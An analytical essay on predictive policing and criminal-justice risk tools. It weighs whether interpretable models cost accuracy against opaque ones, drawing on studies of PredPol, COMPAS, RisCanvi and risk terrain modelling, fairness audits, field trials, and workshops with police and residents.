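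Routine activity theory, which Cohen and Felson proposed in 1979, explains crime in terms of opportunity. A crime needs an offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone who would step in, and people's daily habits determine when these coincide. On a street of commuters, for example, many houses are unguarded at eleven in the morning. Police can therefore try to prevent crime by deterring the offender, protecting the target or supplying a guardian. The theory also explains why some tools use inputs that might otherwise seem odd. Ferguson described an early patrol-management tool that used the day of the week, holidays and sporting events, all of which affect where people are.

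Risk terrain modelling comes closest to identifying causes. The analyst divides a city into a grid and uses regression to estimate how the number of crimes in each cell varies with nearby features such as bars, gang territory or troubled housing complexes. The regression gives each feature a weight. If petrol stations that stay open late have a high weight, police can talk to the owners about lighting or staffing. The R Street Institute reports that tailored responses at places chosen this way reduced crime in Colorado Springs, Glendale, Kansas City and Newark.

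Each theory leaves something out. Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime*, point out that PredPol's near-repeat model ignores social conditions, while risk terrain modelling ignores past crimes and short-term spikes. Combining lasting and temporary risks can improve both the forecast and the explanation. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes a comparison in which a model with both did better than models with only fixed hotspots or only near-repeats. SKALA also combines recent burglaries with the character of each quarter. But an officer cannot tell from a mark on the map which of these put a quarter on the list, and she would need to know that to decide whether to send a patrol or a locksmith.

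### Choosing a model and choosing a kind of policing

If each tool comes with a theory of crime, a police chief who buys one may also be adopting a policy. In *Predictive Policing Theory*, Ferguson argues that chiefs should decide whether they want officers to be agents of social control, civic problem-solvers or partners of the community before they choose software. He draws loose parallels between three tools and three established approaches to policing. PredPol suits hotspot policing, which puts more officers where crime is concentrated. Risk terrain modelling suits problem-oriented policing, in which officers look for the conditions behind a run of crimes and try to change them. He pairs HunchLab with community policing.

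PredPol's formula did not prevent a chief from sending a crime prevention adviser instead of a patrol car to a marked box. But the product made patrol the easy choice, because it gave officers a location without a reason and could report how many minutes they spent there. If a department measures its officers by those minutes, they are likely to spend more time in the box, whatever their chief thinks causes burglary.

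CivicScape, a forecasting tool whose makers published its code in 2017, shows how the choice of data can build a theory of crime into a forecast. Ciston, Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Open-Source Fix Predictive Policing?*, read part of the code and found that it used calls to Philadelphia's non-emergency line, where residents report things like broken street lamps and abandoned cars. The broken windows theory holds that minor disorder leads to serious crime, and Reinhart and Greenhouse describe the research on it as mixed. CivicScape counted these complaints towards a forecast of where to send police, though even someone who accepts the theory could respond to a broken lamp by mending it.

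Outsiders could see this choice only because the code was public. *Predictive Policing and the Politics of Patterns* (Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese, 2018), which draws on research on predictive software and the police who use it, distinguishes four styles of finding patterns, each of which turns a different understanding of crime into a procedure. The paper argues more generally that once the software presents the result as a pattern, its users can't see the reasoning about crime that produced it. For example, an officer who disagrees with the broken windows theory might act on it without ever knowing.

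A designer who never asks why crime happens still has to decide which offences to forecast, which data to use and how long a past crime should count. Those decisions contain assumptions about crime, and it is better to make them knowingly. This is a good answer to the claim that large datasets have made theory unnecessary. *Is Big Data challenging criminology?* discusses the prediction that "what" will replace "why", with predictive policing as its test case. Galis, Gundhus and Vradis (2025), in *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing*, also describe a shift from thinking about causes to correlations and probabilities.

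A force can expose these assumptions by publishing its inputs, its target and its planned response. Residents could then debate street lighting without having to follow the calculations. Publishing the code alone may not be enough. CivicScape's makers published theirs but withheld the crime records, so Ciston and colleagues could not reconstruct how the tool worked in practice.

### What the model has learned to predict

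The choice of target deserves particular scrutiny. If a department trains a model on drug arrests and uses it to forecast drug dealing, the model forecasts where officers will make drug arrests, which depends on where the department sends them as well as on where people deal. The forecasts may still be accurate, because officers may return to the same corners the next year and make arrests there again. If they do, a manager who compares the forecasts with the new arrests will not see the problem.

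Researchers call this a problem of construct validity: a measure may not capture what its users think it does. It also affects person-based tools. COMPAS uses rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) blames the people who made that choice more than the software. Their choice was difficult because rearrests for violence, the more meaningful outcome, are fairly rare, so there may be too few to train a model. Arrests for any offence are plentiful but are a weaker measure of danger. The validity problem is likely to be worst for drug and traffic offences, which, as *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes, police find largely through proactive work.

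*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a check for a related fault. A model that measures the risk of rearrest should predict rearrest better than it predicts something it isn't meant to measure, such as whether the defendant is under 25. If it doesn't, it may do little more than identify young defendants. Passing the check would not prove that the model measures offending, because rearrest is a debatable proxy for it.

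These objections require only disclosure of what the model predicts and what data it uses. A points table trained on drug arrests would be fully interpretable and still have the same fault. Designers who recognise the problem can also choose different data. Ratcliffe said his team kept arrests and other police-generated records out of its algorithm for predicting victimisation and relied on crimes that victims had reported.

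### When a forecast is enough

People who judge tools by their results can accept most of this and still deny that police need an explanation, because forecasting and causal explanation are different tasks. Past burglaries predict future ones whether they cause them or only show which targets are easy, so a hotspot map can work in both Newville and Oldville. Ratcliffe cited a Swedish study in which data on past crimes predicted future crime well without any information about the places or their residents.

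Success at explaining crime is also poor evidence of success at predicting it, and vice versa. Joshi and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of crime models for using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a model for fitting the data it was built on and penalises complexity. They say a model can score well without being the best at predicting new crimes. They also cite research in which a random forest predicted crime more accurately than risk terrain modelling, even though only risk terrain modelling identifies features that police could change.

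Patrols may also deter burglars whatever the cause of the burglaries. A marked car could deter a burglar coming back for the television as well as one who has just noticed the alley. To justify the patrol, the police need to know that patrols deter burglars, and they can learn this from a randomised trial without knowing why the street has burglaries. In Ratcliffe's randomised trial in Philadelphia, there was less property crime where marked cars were posted, though the number of crimes prevented was small.

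A force that has only patrol cars to send could reasonably stop there, but the cause still affects how long the cars should stay. In Newville they could leave after a month, but in Oldville burglars could wait for them to go. The cause may also affect where the burglars go instead. *Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors* (2025) warns that purely predictive methods give police no information about the knock-on effects of a crackdown, including the risk that crime will move elsewhere. Police can also often call on people who can do more than patrol, such as landlords, councils and residents. Lee found only six studies with strong designs, and their results were mixed, but he concluded from them that matching the response to the prediction was a key to success.

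Knowing the mechanism does not guarantee a good response either. The National Policing Institute (2018) reported on an experiment in which residents were warned about near-repeat burglary. The theory behind the warnings was reasonably sound, but they had no significant effect on burglary. Farrell and Pease would probably have expected this result, since they insist that telling people about a risk is not enough and that somebody has to fix the doors and windows.

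### Why explainable software may not supply a cause

Explainable software can identify the inputs that mattered most to a random forest's predictions, but an input can be important to a prediction without having any effect on the crime predicted. Those inputs are therefore not a reliable diagnosis of the causes police are missing.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows this with an example about diabetes. In its simplified formula, a patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 40 if he has diabetes, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate he ate at breakfast, plus some random variation. A reading of 125 therefore suggests diabetes in a patient who skipped breakfast but not in one who ate 100 units. A good model will take breakfast into account, and the popular Shapley method of feature attribution will then show large breakfasts lowering the predicted probability of diabetes. The attribution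 correctly describes how breakfast changes the prediction, but it is not evidence that eating more carbohydrate prevents diabetes.

The same thing could easily happen with crime. A city might use a victim survey to measure how many burglaries each district really has, then train a model to estimate that number from police records and residents' willingness to report crime. If two districts have the same number of recorded burglaries, the one where people report more readily probably has fewer burglaries in total. The attribution would therefore show willingness to report lowering the estimate. A police chief might conclude that a campaign to encourage reporting would prevent burglaries, when its only direct effect would be to put more of them on record.

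Martin and Haufe's remedy is a calculation that accounts for cause and effect, but somebody has to supply the causal diagram first. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead tries to infer the causal relations from the data. Martin and Haufe doubt that this is possible in general, because different causal structures can produce the same observations. If they are right, a police force needs some criminology before it can interpret the attribution, so the attribution can't replace criminology.

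Interpretable models have the same limitation. Anyone can read the weights in Reinhart and Greenhouse's model of crime in Pittsburgh, which show that burglary was higher in blocks with a larger share of black residents and lower in blocks where more people owned their homes. Reinhart and Greenhouse warn that both results probably reflect poverty, which the model left out. A reader who mistook the weights for causes would think that burglars chose blocks because of the residents' race.

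Even the features named in a risk terrain map may not be the ones that attract crime. In another simulation, Reinhart and Greenhouse placed a feature that attracted crime in a central square and a harmless feature in a ring around it. Some of the crimes in the square triggered others just outside, so an ordinary regression gave the harmless feature a positive weight. If the square were full of bars and the ring full of car parks, police might redesign the car parks even though they didn't attract crime.

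A police force can still use such a map if it treats the named features as leads to investigate. In the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025), Nancy La Vigne describes a Newark project that did this with maps of gun violence. Residents saw that shootings seemed to cluster around bodegas, small neighbourhood grocery shops, and asked why. They interviewed owners and customers and discussed the answers at several meetings, and the project then installed street lighting. Some kinds of violent crime fell afterwards, including around some of the bodegas. La Vigne gave no comparison with similar streets that had no new lights, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the lights caused.

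## The case for judging models by their results, and whether opaque models predict better

The statistician Richard Berk argues that forecasting crime and explaining it are separate tasks, and that a parole board needs the forecast. He built a random forest model for Pennsylvania's parole board, and told Bloomberg in 2016 that he would use sunspots or shoe size as inputs if they helped. On this view, the board should judge the model by how often its forecasts are right, which it can measure by testing the model on people whose records were not used to build it. Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, credit the Pennsylvania tool with reducing both violent and non-violent crime, though Berk evaluated it himself.

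### The argument from results

Accuracy matters morally because a parole board's mistakes harm people. The board may release a man who then stabs someone, or keep a harmless man in prison. If a random forest would make fewer mistakes of both kinds than a points table, a board that chose the table because people can read it would be accepting some extra stabbings and some extra years in prison in exchange for an explanation.

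Officials still have to decide which mistake is worse, and anyone can debate that choice without knowing how the model works. Verrey and colleagues mention an agency that treated paroling one future murderer as being as bad as wrongly refusing parole to ten low-risk people. Police in Durham, in northern England, made a similar choice with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), a random forest they used from 2018 to 2021. According to *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026), HART's designers accepted more "cautious errors", which overestimate a person's risk, in order to have fewer "dangerous errors", which underestimate it.

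Someone will assess the risk even without a tool. Kent and colleagues therefore argue that an imperfect tool is often better than none. They cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies with direct comparisons, which found that tools were generally more accurate than unstructured human judgement. One study found that when British officers graded the risk of domestic abuse using the DASH questionnaire, their predictions were not much better than chance.

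Human judgement is also hard to inspect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an early study of bail hearings in which judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The review also describes work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained boosted decision trees, another complex method that combines many small trees, on American bail cases. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. However, "crime" in this study mostly meant failing to appear in court, and nobody has tested this approach in real courts.

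Studies do not always find that algorithms outperform judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a comparison in which the Public Safety Assessment, a published points table that many American courts use before trial, made more mistakes than the judges and was needlessly harsh about cash bail. In other research, a minority of judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they considered aggravating details that it lacked. In the first randomised trial of a risk score in court, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score made about as many errors as those who did not.

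In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and three co-authors argued that we apply a double standard when we demand fuller explanations from machines than from people. We accept a reason such as "he has missed three court dates" from a judge without asking her to describe the activity in her brain, even though she may be wrong about what moved her. Zerilli and his co-authors say machines should also give reasons of this sort, and that a demand for the whole calculation asks for more than we ask of people.

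An obvious reply is that people can question a judge and hold her responsible, whereas nobody can discipline a random forest. A lawyer can also cross-examine an officer about what he saw, and an appeal court can overturn a decision that rests on bad reasons. Defenders of opaque tools can respond that a judge who uses a score remains responsible for her decision, but she can answer only for the part she understands. If the score changed her decision and she cannot say what went into it, questioning her will not reveal why the score was high or low.

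I don't think the reply shows that every model must be interpretable, because people can also be responsible for their choice of tool. A parole board could defend its reliance on a forecast with good evidence of how often such forecasts are wrong, much as a court relies on a laboratory test that the judge could not perform. Juries in England and the United States convict people without giving reasons, and the law accepts this because of the rules that govern jury trials. But evidence of error rates would not let the board tell a prisoner why his own score was high, which the argument from contestation requires.

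### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, showed how much an outsider can learn about a model from its results alone. Its reporters had no access to the COMPAS formula, but they obtained the scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had reoffended within two years. Among defendants who had not reoffended, about 45 per cent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, against about 23 per cent of white defendants. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that, among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated white defendants low-risk almost twice as often as black defendants.

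Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Similar shares of the black and white defendants flagged by COMPAS went on to reoffend. The gap ProPublica found arose because black defendants had a higher recorded reoffending rate overall.

Both sides' calculations were correct, as an invented example shows. In each group below, the tool flags 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

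| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get one. The general rule is:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

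Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *c* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If *v* and *c* are the same for two groups, the group with the higher *p* must have the higher false-positive rate. A designer can equalise the false-positive rates only by letting *v* or *c* differ. Kent and colleagues think the right choice depends on how the score is used, because a false alarm that brings someone extra help does less harm than one that keeps them in custody.

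Publishing the formula would not have changed any of this. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which a model that used only age produced a similar racial disparity in errors. A reader could understand that model completely and not suspect the disparity until someone counted the mistakes. This is the best evidence for outcome audits, and it suggests that interpretable models need them too. ProPublica's explanation of why the scores differed was weaker. It fitted its own regression to the scores and concluded that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal record, which critics disputed because the regression only approximated COMPAS.

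Auditors also face the same gap in the data as parole boards, since nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Filling the gap with data on released people who have similar records is risky, because the judge may have jailed the others for something the records do not show. Kleinberg and colleagues studied courts that assigned cases to judges at random. Some judges were more lenient than others, so the people they released gave some idea of what defendants jailed by stricter judges would have done if released.

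A difference between groups may also be due to chance, particularly in a small county. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) offers a way to test for this and applies it to models trained on data that the US National Institute of Justice assembled in 2021. Studies also tend to overstate a tool's performance when an author has a financial interest in it, according to Kent and colleagues, who found no independent evaluation of OASys. A public body that wants the public to trust results over explanations therefore has to give the scores and outcomes to someone it does not control.

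### Whether complexity helps to predict reoffending

This argument assumes that an agency gains accuracy by accepting an opaque model, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says is generally untrue. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. She says simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, such as age and number of convictions. She allows that some problem might need a black box, though she had not met one in her work on criminal justice, medicine, finance or electricity.

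She gives a reason why readable models may do better over time. When she and her colleagues tried to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms they compared on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. They made larger gains by reading the results, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. A police analyst might similarly notice that a model gives great weight to one station's arrests and discover that the station had been recording them twice.

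The best-known test is Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of Broward County defendants. The recruits' predictions were right 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS. A simple formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which has 137 inputs. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) identifies the two inputs as age and number of prior convictions.

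The result with the online recruits has not held up well under other conditions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and got similar figures on the same data. But the original recruits had learned after every guess whether they were right, which judges almost never do. In a second dataset, where only 11 per cent of defendants were rearrested for violence, people without this feedback were right 60 per cent of the time and COMPAS 89 per cent. A model that predicted no violence from anybody would also have scored 89 per cent, so simple accuracy can make a tool look better than it is. In a third dataset, with more facts about each person, the half whom the recruits ranked as riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who later returned to prison, compared with 80 per cent for the half ranked riskiest by a statistical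 model.

That model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The experiment therefore supports the claim that statistics predict better than intuition, but an agency could get that benefit from a formula that a patient person can follow. The two-input formula is also weaker evidence about complexity than people often suppose, because COMPAS, though secret, is not complex as far as outsiders can tell. Dressel and Farid showed that its secrecy and 137 inputs added little accuracy, but they did not compare a simple model with a complex one of the kind Berk builds.

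Wang and colleagues used records of 1,954 people in Broward County and about 250,000 records from Kentucky to predict six types of reoffending over periods of six months and two years. They measured performance by the AUC, or area under the curve. Like the C-index in the Ministry of Justice's tables, it shows how often a model ranks a person who reoffends above one who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of American pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

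Over two years, the best interpretable model and the best opaque one differed by 0.003 to 0.017 in Broward and by 0.007 to 0.009 in Kentucky. The largest difference in any test was 0.026. A difference of 0.01 means that the better model correctly orders about one more of every hundred such pairs.

One of their models fits on a postcard. A Broward defendant gets one point for being 31 or younger, one for having at least four earlier misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the past three years. The formula is:

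probability of a new charge within two years = 1/(1 + e^(2 − points))

This gives 12 per cent for no points, 27 per cent for one, 50 per cent for two and 73 per cent for three, which a defendant could check in court.

However, the interpretable models that matched the random forests and boosted trees were usually not the postcard-sized points tables. In Kentucky the tables did worse than the other interpretable models, and on general reoffending over two years a table did slightly worse than the Public Safety Assessment. One of the better-performing interpretable models had 28 terms built from 14 facts about the defendant, and another was a set of curves. A defence lawyer could work through either, but few judges would memorise one. Since "interpretable" covers both these models and the postcard-sized tables, how much accuracy is lost depends on how simple a model a court demands.

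The same study, by Wang and colleagues, also found that models were less accurate outside the place where they were trained. When ordinary models trained in Kentucky were tested in Broward, their AUC for general reoffending over two years fell by 0.035 to 0.060. When models were trained in Broward and tested in Kentucky, it fell by up to 0.086 for ordinary models and up to 0.120 for interpretable ones. A county that buys a model built elsewhere may therefore lose several times as much accuracy as one that insists on a model its judges can read.

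The National Institute of Justice held a forecasting contest in 2021 using records of people released on parole in Georgia. It ranked entries mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a rearrest and 0 for none. The contest was a fair test of forecasting skill because it rewarded accurate forecasts whatever the method. However, its results are poor evidence on whether opaque models predict better, since the teams differed in how they prepared the data as well as in the models they chose.

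### Newer comparisons

The most useful recent test comes from Catalonia, whose prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In 2024, an outside audit recommended replacing its logistic regression with CatBoost, a boosted decision-tree method. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, compared CatBoost with a points table that uses whole-number weights. They assembled records of 17,542 releases and tested the models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 per cent returned to prison within five years for a new crime.

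Singh and Castillo scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of reoffenders a model catches and the share of other people it clears. CatBoost scored 70.7 per cent and the points table 70.0. The table would have missed about 27 more of the roughly 545 reoffenders than CatBoost and wrongly flagged about 48 fewer of the roughly 1,336 other people. The largest gap in false-positive rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality was 11.4 percentage points for CatBoost and 2.5 for the table. Both models were required to raise the estimated risk whenever an adverse factor got worse, which may have lowered CatBoost's score a little.

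RisCanvi scored only 55.3 per cent and missed 84 per cent of the reoffenders. It too is a simple formula, so a prison service can't assume that a simple model is good. The two new models had far more training data, and that seems to have mattered much more than the choice between them.

Singh and Castillo also found a problem with judging models by results alone. They produced 78 points tables with similar accuracy and similar error gaps between groups. Two tables picked at random gave the same label to about 91 per cent of people, but around 30 per cent of prisoners did not get the same label from all 78. Any of the tables would pass an outcome audit, so a prisoner's label could depend on which one the prison installed. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the tables produces. This slightly raised balanced accuracy, to 70.6 per cent, and a prisoner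 can still see the table behind his score.

Reviews of other studies support the same conclusion, though less precisely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the evidence that machine learning beats older methods is mixed, and suggest that age, criminal history and employment are too few and too simple for complex methods to find much in them. Verrey and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier studies of reoffending. Seven tested logistic regression or a related method, which performed best in five according to the paper's table and in three according to its text. But when they built their own models from 346,685 British conviction records, they chose boosted trees to forecast general reoffending. Complex models also performed slightly but consistently better on the Kentucky data, the larger of Wang and colleagues' two datasets.

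Some published results make opaque models look much better than this. In *Machine learning for violence prediction*, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies of opaque models and found AUC values from 0.68 to 0.99. They judged 31 of the studies at high risk of bias. Half of the 40 models had fewer than ten violent outcomes for each input, when a complex method needs at least twenty. With so few cases, a model can fit the quirks of the people in its data and then predict badly for anyone else. Only three studies tested a model on people from another place or time. Figures like these do not justify buying an opaque model.

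### Field trials of place-based tools

Most trials of patrol forecasts don't compare opaque models with transparent ones. In 2015, George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had a stake in PredPol, published a randomised trial from Los Angeles. On each day of the trial, officers received patrol boxes from either the earthquake formula or a crime analyst, with the source chosen at random. The formula's boxes captured about 2.2 times as much crime. At average levels of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4 per cent when officers followed the formula, while patrols in the analyst's boxes had no statistically significant effect. This is good evidence that the formula forecast better than the analyst. But the trial compared a formula that was already public with a person, so it doesn't show what a chief would lose by choosing a model that his officers can follow.

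The National Institute of Justice funded a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, and, as the R Street Institute notes, used the RAND Corporation to evaluate it. Randomly chosen police districts received forecasts from a logistic regression, while the others kept using maps of recent crime. RAND found no statistically significant difference in property crime. The trial was small and some districts did not follow the plan, so RAND could have missed a modest benefit. The result is not evidence against opaque models, because a regression is among the easier models to interpret.

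Ratcliffe's trial in Philadelphia compared ways of responding to crime forecasts. He and his colleagues randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. The first sent a marked car to the boxes where crime was predicted, the second sent an unmarked car, the third only told officers where the boxes were, and the fourth carried on as usual. Property crime was 31 per cent lower than expected with the marked cars, but the boxes had so few crimes that the result was not statistically significant. The same software made all the forecasts, so the trial could not compare an opaque model with a readable one.

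In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, an American news organisation, compared 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with the crimes later reported to police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5 per cent. Patrols guided by the predictions could have prevented some of the crimes, but a police captain told the reporters that the department had hardly used the software.

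Plainfield's low hit rate means that an officer will rarely find a burglar in a given box, but it does not show that the forecasts were worse than the alternatives. Each box covers about a block for a single shift, and most blocks have no crime during most shifts. The Los Angeles trial measured the share of all crime that fell inside the boxes, which can double even when nearly every box has no crime. Finding out whether Plainfield wasted its money would require drawing the same number of boxes from a plain hotspot map and counting how many matched crimes.

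None of the four comparisons isolates the effect of opacity on prediction. Joshi and colleagues cite one that comes closer, in which a random forest outperformed risk terrain modelling, but the two methods may not have had the same information. A proper test would give a random forest and a readable model the same records for the same streets, as Wang and colleagues did with records on defendants.

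### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

In the best comparisons of tools that score people from their age, criminal record and a questionnaire, opaque models outperform transparent ones by between zero and about 0.03 of AUC, and usually by less than 0.02. In Catalonia the difference was less than one percentage point of balanced accuracy. In a large prison system, even this small difference could mean some crimes that a better forecast would have helped to prevent, and Berk would be right to count them.

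An opaque model's advantage in accuracy may shrink in daily use. Rudin points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 answers and that staff make typing errors. If they get one answer in a hundred wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. With only three answers, about 3 per cent will. Researchers who compare models on cleaned data don't see this difference.

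Requiring interpretable models could reduce predictive accuracy more where the data are richer. Liu and Li (2023), in *Is Machine Learning Unsafe and Irresponsible in Social Sciences?*, object that the usual comparisons test simple models against decades-old algorithms on tables of official records, where complexity helps least. They expect newer methods to gain more from interviews, text and video. That is plausible, since a points table cannot process the text of a police report, and Kozhevnikova and colleagues also reserve black boxes for highly complex data. But few forces have tested such tools, and one that uses officers' free-text notes could also pick up their prejudices. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) does report that a black box predicted better than an interpretable model, with an AUC of 0.917 against 0.900. Both values are far higher than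 those achieved when predicting reoffending from ordinary records, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy a court would lose by using an interpretable model.

For patrol maps, it is unknown how much accuracy would be lost by requiring a readable model. Place-based tools combine data on many streets, weeks and kinds of event, which gives a complex model more to work with than a defendant's record does. The random forest also outperformed risk terrain modelling, so opaque models may have a real advantage here. A force that wants to use one should have to show how much better it forecasts than a good readable model on the force's own streets.

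## The case that explanations cannot make these tools acceptable, and what users do with them

Some people object to predictive policing itself, both to the records behind a prediction and to what police do with it. They would still object even if a police force proved that its opaque model forecasts better than any interpretable one. If Chicago police had given Robert McDaniel a complete and accurate explanation of his score, they would still have come to his door to warn him about violence that had not happened.

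Some critics add that explanations make matters worse. A score with a reason attached looks more respectable than one without, so an officer may act on it more readily and the public may object to it less. This claim needs separate evidence. Whether the state should score people at all is largely a moral question, but researchers can test whether explanations make people trust the scores, and several have.

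### A workshop where police and residents rejected risk scores

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day British workshop on 13 uses of AI in policing. The 30 participants were 15 police, 11 community representatives who work on reducing racial bias, and four academics. In mixed groups, they read a short information sheet on each use, which gave an example, its aim and its known risks. Each group could then rate the use as low risk, medium risk (deploy only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or unacceptable.

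Six groups discussed tools that score individuals, such as COMPAS and OASys. Four called them unacceptable and two gave no rating. No other use had such a bad result. The three groups that rated hotspot mapping all chose medium.

The groups gave different kinds of reasons for their ratings of hotspot maps and risk scores. They thought it legitimate for police to plan where to send officers, but objected to the maps' reliance on arrest data and the aim of making more arrests. They could imagine a better version with wider data that councils and other agencies could use too. With risk scores, they objected to the idea itself. One worksheet had the comment that "bias issues are still baked into this", and another had the question of whether a score would prevent any reoffending. Some participants wanted to ask instead what would help the person not to reoffend, such as a flat or a job.

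An explanation would not answer either objection. It would leave prejudiced arrests in the data, and learning why he scored 8 does not make a man less likely to reoffend. But the objection about usefulness is less convincing against OASys, because staff also use it to plan supervision, as Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge.

The purpose of a score also seems to have mattered. Tools that predict who will become a victim also score individuals, but two groups called them unacceptable and three chose medium. If the groups had objected only to predicting what will happen to a particular person, they should have rated these tools the same as the other tools that score individuals.

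Nobody at the workshop asked whether an explanation would change a rating, so the evidence on that is indirect. Most groups accepted live facial recognition for serious crimes, on conditions that included knowing who was on the watchlist, where police used the cameras and what the results were. Participants evidently cared about transparency when they accepted a tool's purpose, but it doesn't seem to have been what they found missing from risk scores.

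The organisers recruited mainly through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a British police programme to reduce racial disparities, so the community representatives were mostly people willing to work with the police. People who refuse to were absent, and they might well have rejected hotspot maps too. Jorgensen and colleagues say that citing their work in support of adopting any technology would be a misuse of it. However, they also cite interviews with 40 people working for Police Scotland, in which officers, like campaigners, were averse to predictive risk assessment.

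### One finding of bias, several conclusions

Research in Chicago helps explain why some critics expect little from disclosure. In 2022, academics at the University of Chicago published an open-source tool that forecasts where crime will occur. They also used it to study the police, and found that when crime rose in wealthier neighbourhoods, arrests there rose too, whereas in poor neighbourhoods arrest rates fell. The developers called this enforcement bias and suggested distributing patrols according to need.

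Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, asked 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about bias in policing and about the tool, which no police force had deployed at the time. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers and five were in the public sector, including two police officers. The participants drew incompatible conclusions from evidence of bias. Several researchers wanted a fairer distribution of patrols. One of the officers saw no over-policing to correct, saying "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." The leader of an organisation for people leaving prison said the system could not be neutral and that nobody should use it.

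That officer also liked the tool's openness. He called it "a winner" because it met the demand for accountability and transparency, which he described as "buzzwords", and he thought AI could help the force market itself as open. He did not understand how the tool worked, which he took as a sign that "smarter minds" had built it, so he could not have used the public code to question a forecast. Ziosi and Pruss also heard from an academic researcher with a doctorate who reported barely understanding the method.

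He is only one officer, and Ziosi and Pruss, who oppose such tools, managed to interview only two. Their account also includes evidence that information about policing does not always strengthen the police. Chicago closed its Strategic Subject List after investigations showed it was inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased, and decided to end its contract for the gunshot detector ShotSpotter after similar findings. One group of researchers used freedom of information requests to assemble and publish data on police misconduct. But the investigators in these cases exposed results without needing an explanation of anyone's individual score.

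### The interpreter's trap

An explanation might lend a score authority even if nobody finds it especially convincing, because it gives an official something to write down. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, an author's summary of a paper in *AI & Society*, bases this argument on the use of COMPAS.

Suppose a judge sees a high score for a defendant she would otherwise release. She may doubt the score because it depends on proxies such as past arrests. But if she departs from it, she has only her own judgement to rely on, which looks weak beside a number with science behind it. Releasing him is also riskier for her than detaining him, because people will ask why she ignored the warning if he attacks someone, whereas she can cite the score to defend a decision to detain him.

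A post hoc explanation then supplies wording, such as "prior arrests", that sounds like a judge's reason. It may misdescribe what the model computed, and even if accurate, it does not settle whether those arrests justify keeping this man in jail. The author calls the result "accountability washing", meaning that the explanation turns an uncertain prediction into a decision the institution can defend.

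The incentives are plausible, and judges faced some of them before they had risk scores. The paper builds a concept from a case study and does not count decisions, so it does not show how strong the incentives are. The bail research described earlier found that judges do overrule algorithms, some of them to good effect, so judges can resist this pressure.

The argument supports interpretable models for decisions of this kind, together with a right to contest the result, rather than a ban. On this view, interpretability is necessary but insufficient. The right to contest matters more, because a readable model might make it even safer for a judge to agree with the score. She could point to a published points table with more confidence than to a generated explanation. Her position changes only if a defence lawyer can challenge the score in front of her and the court treats it as contestable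 evidence.

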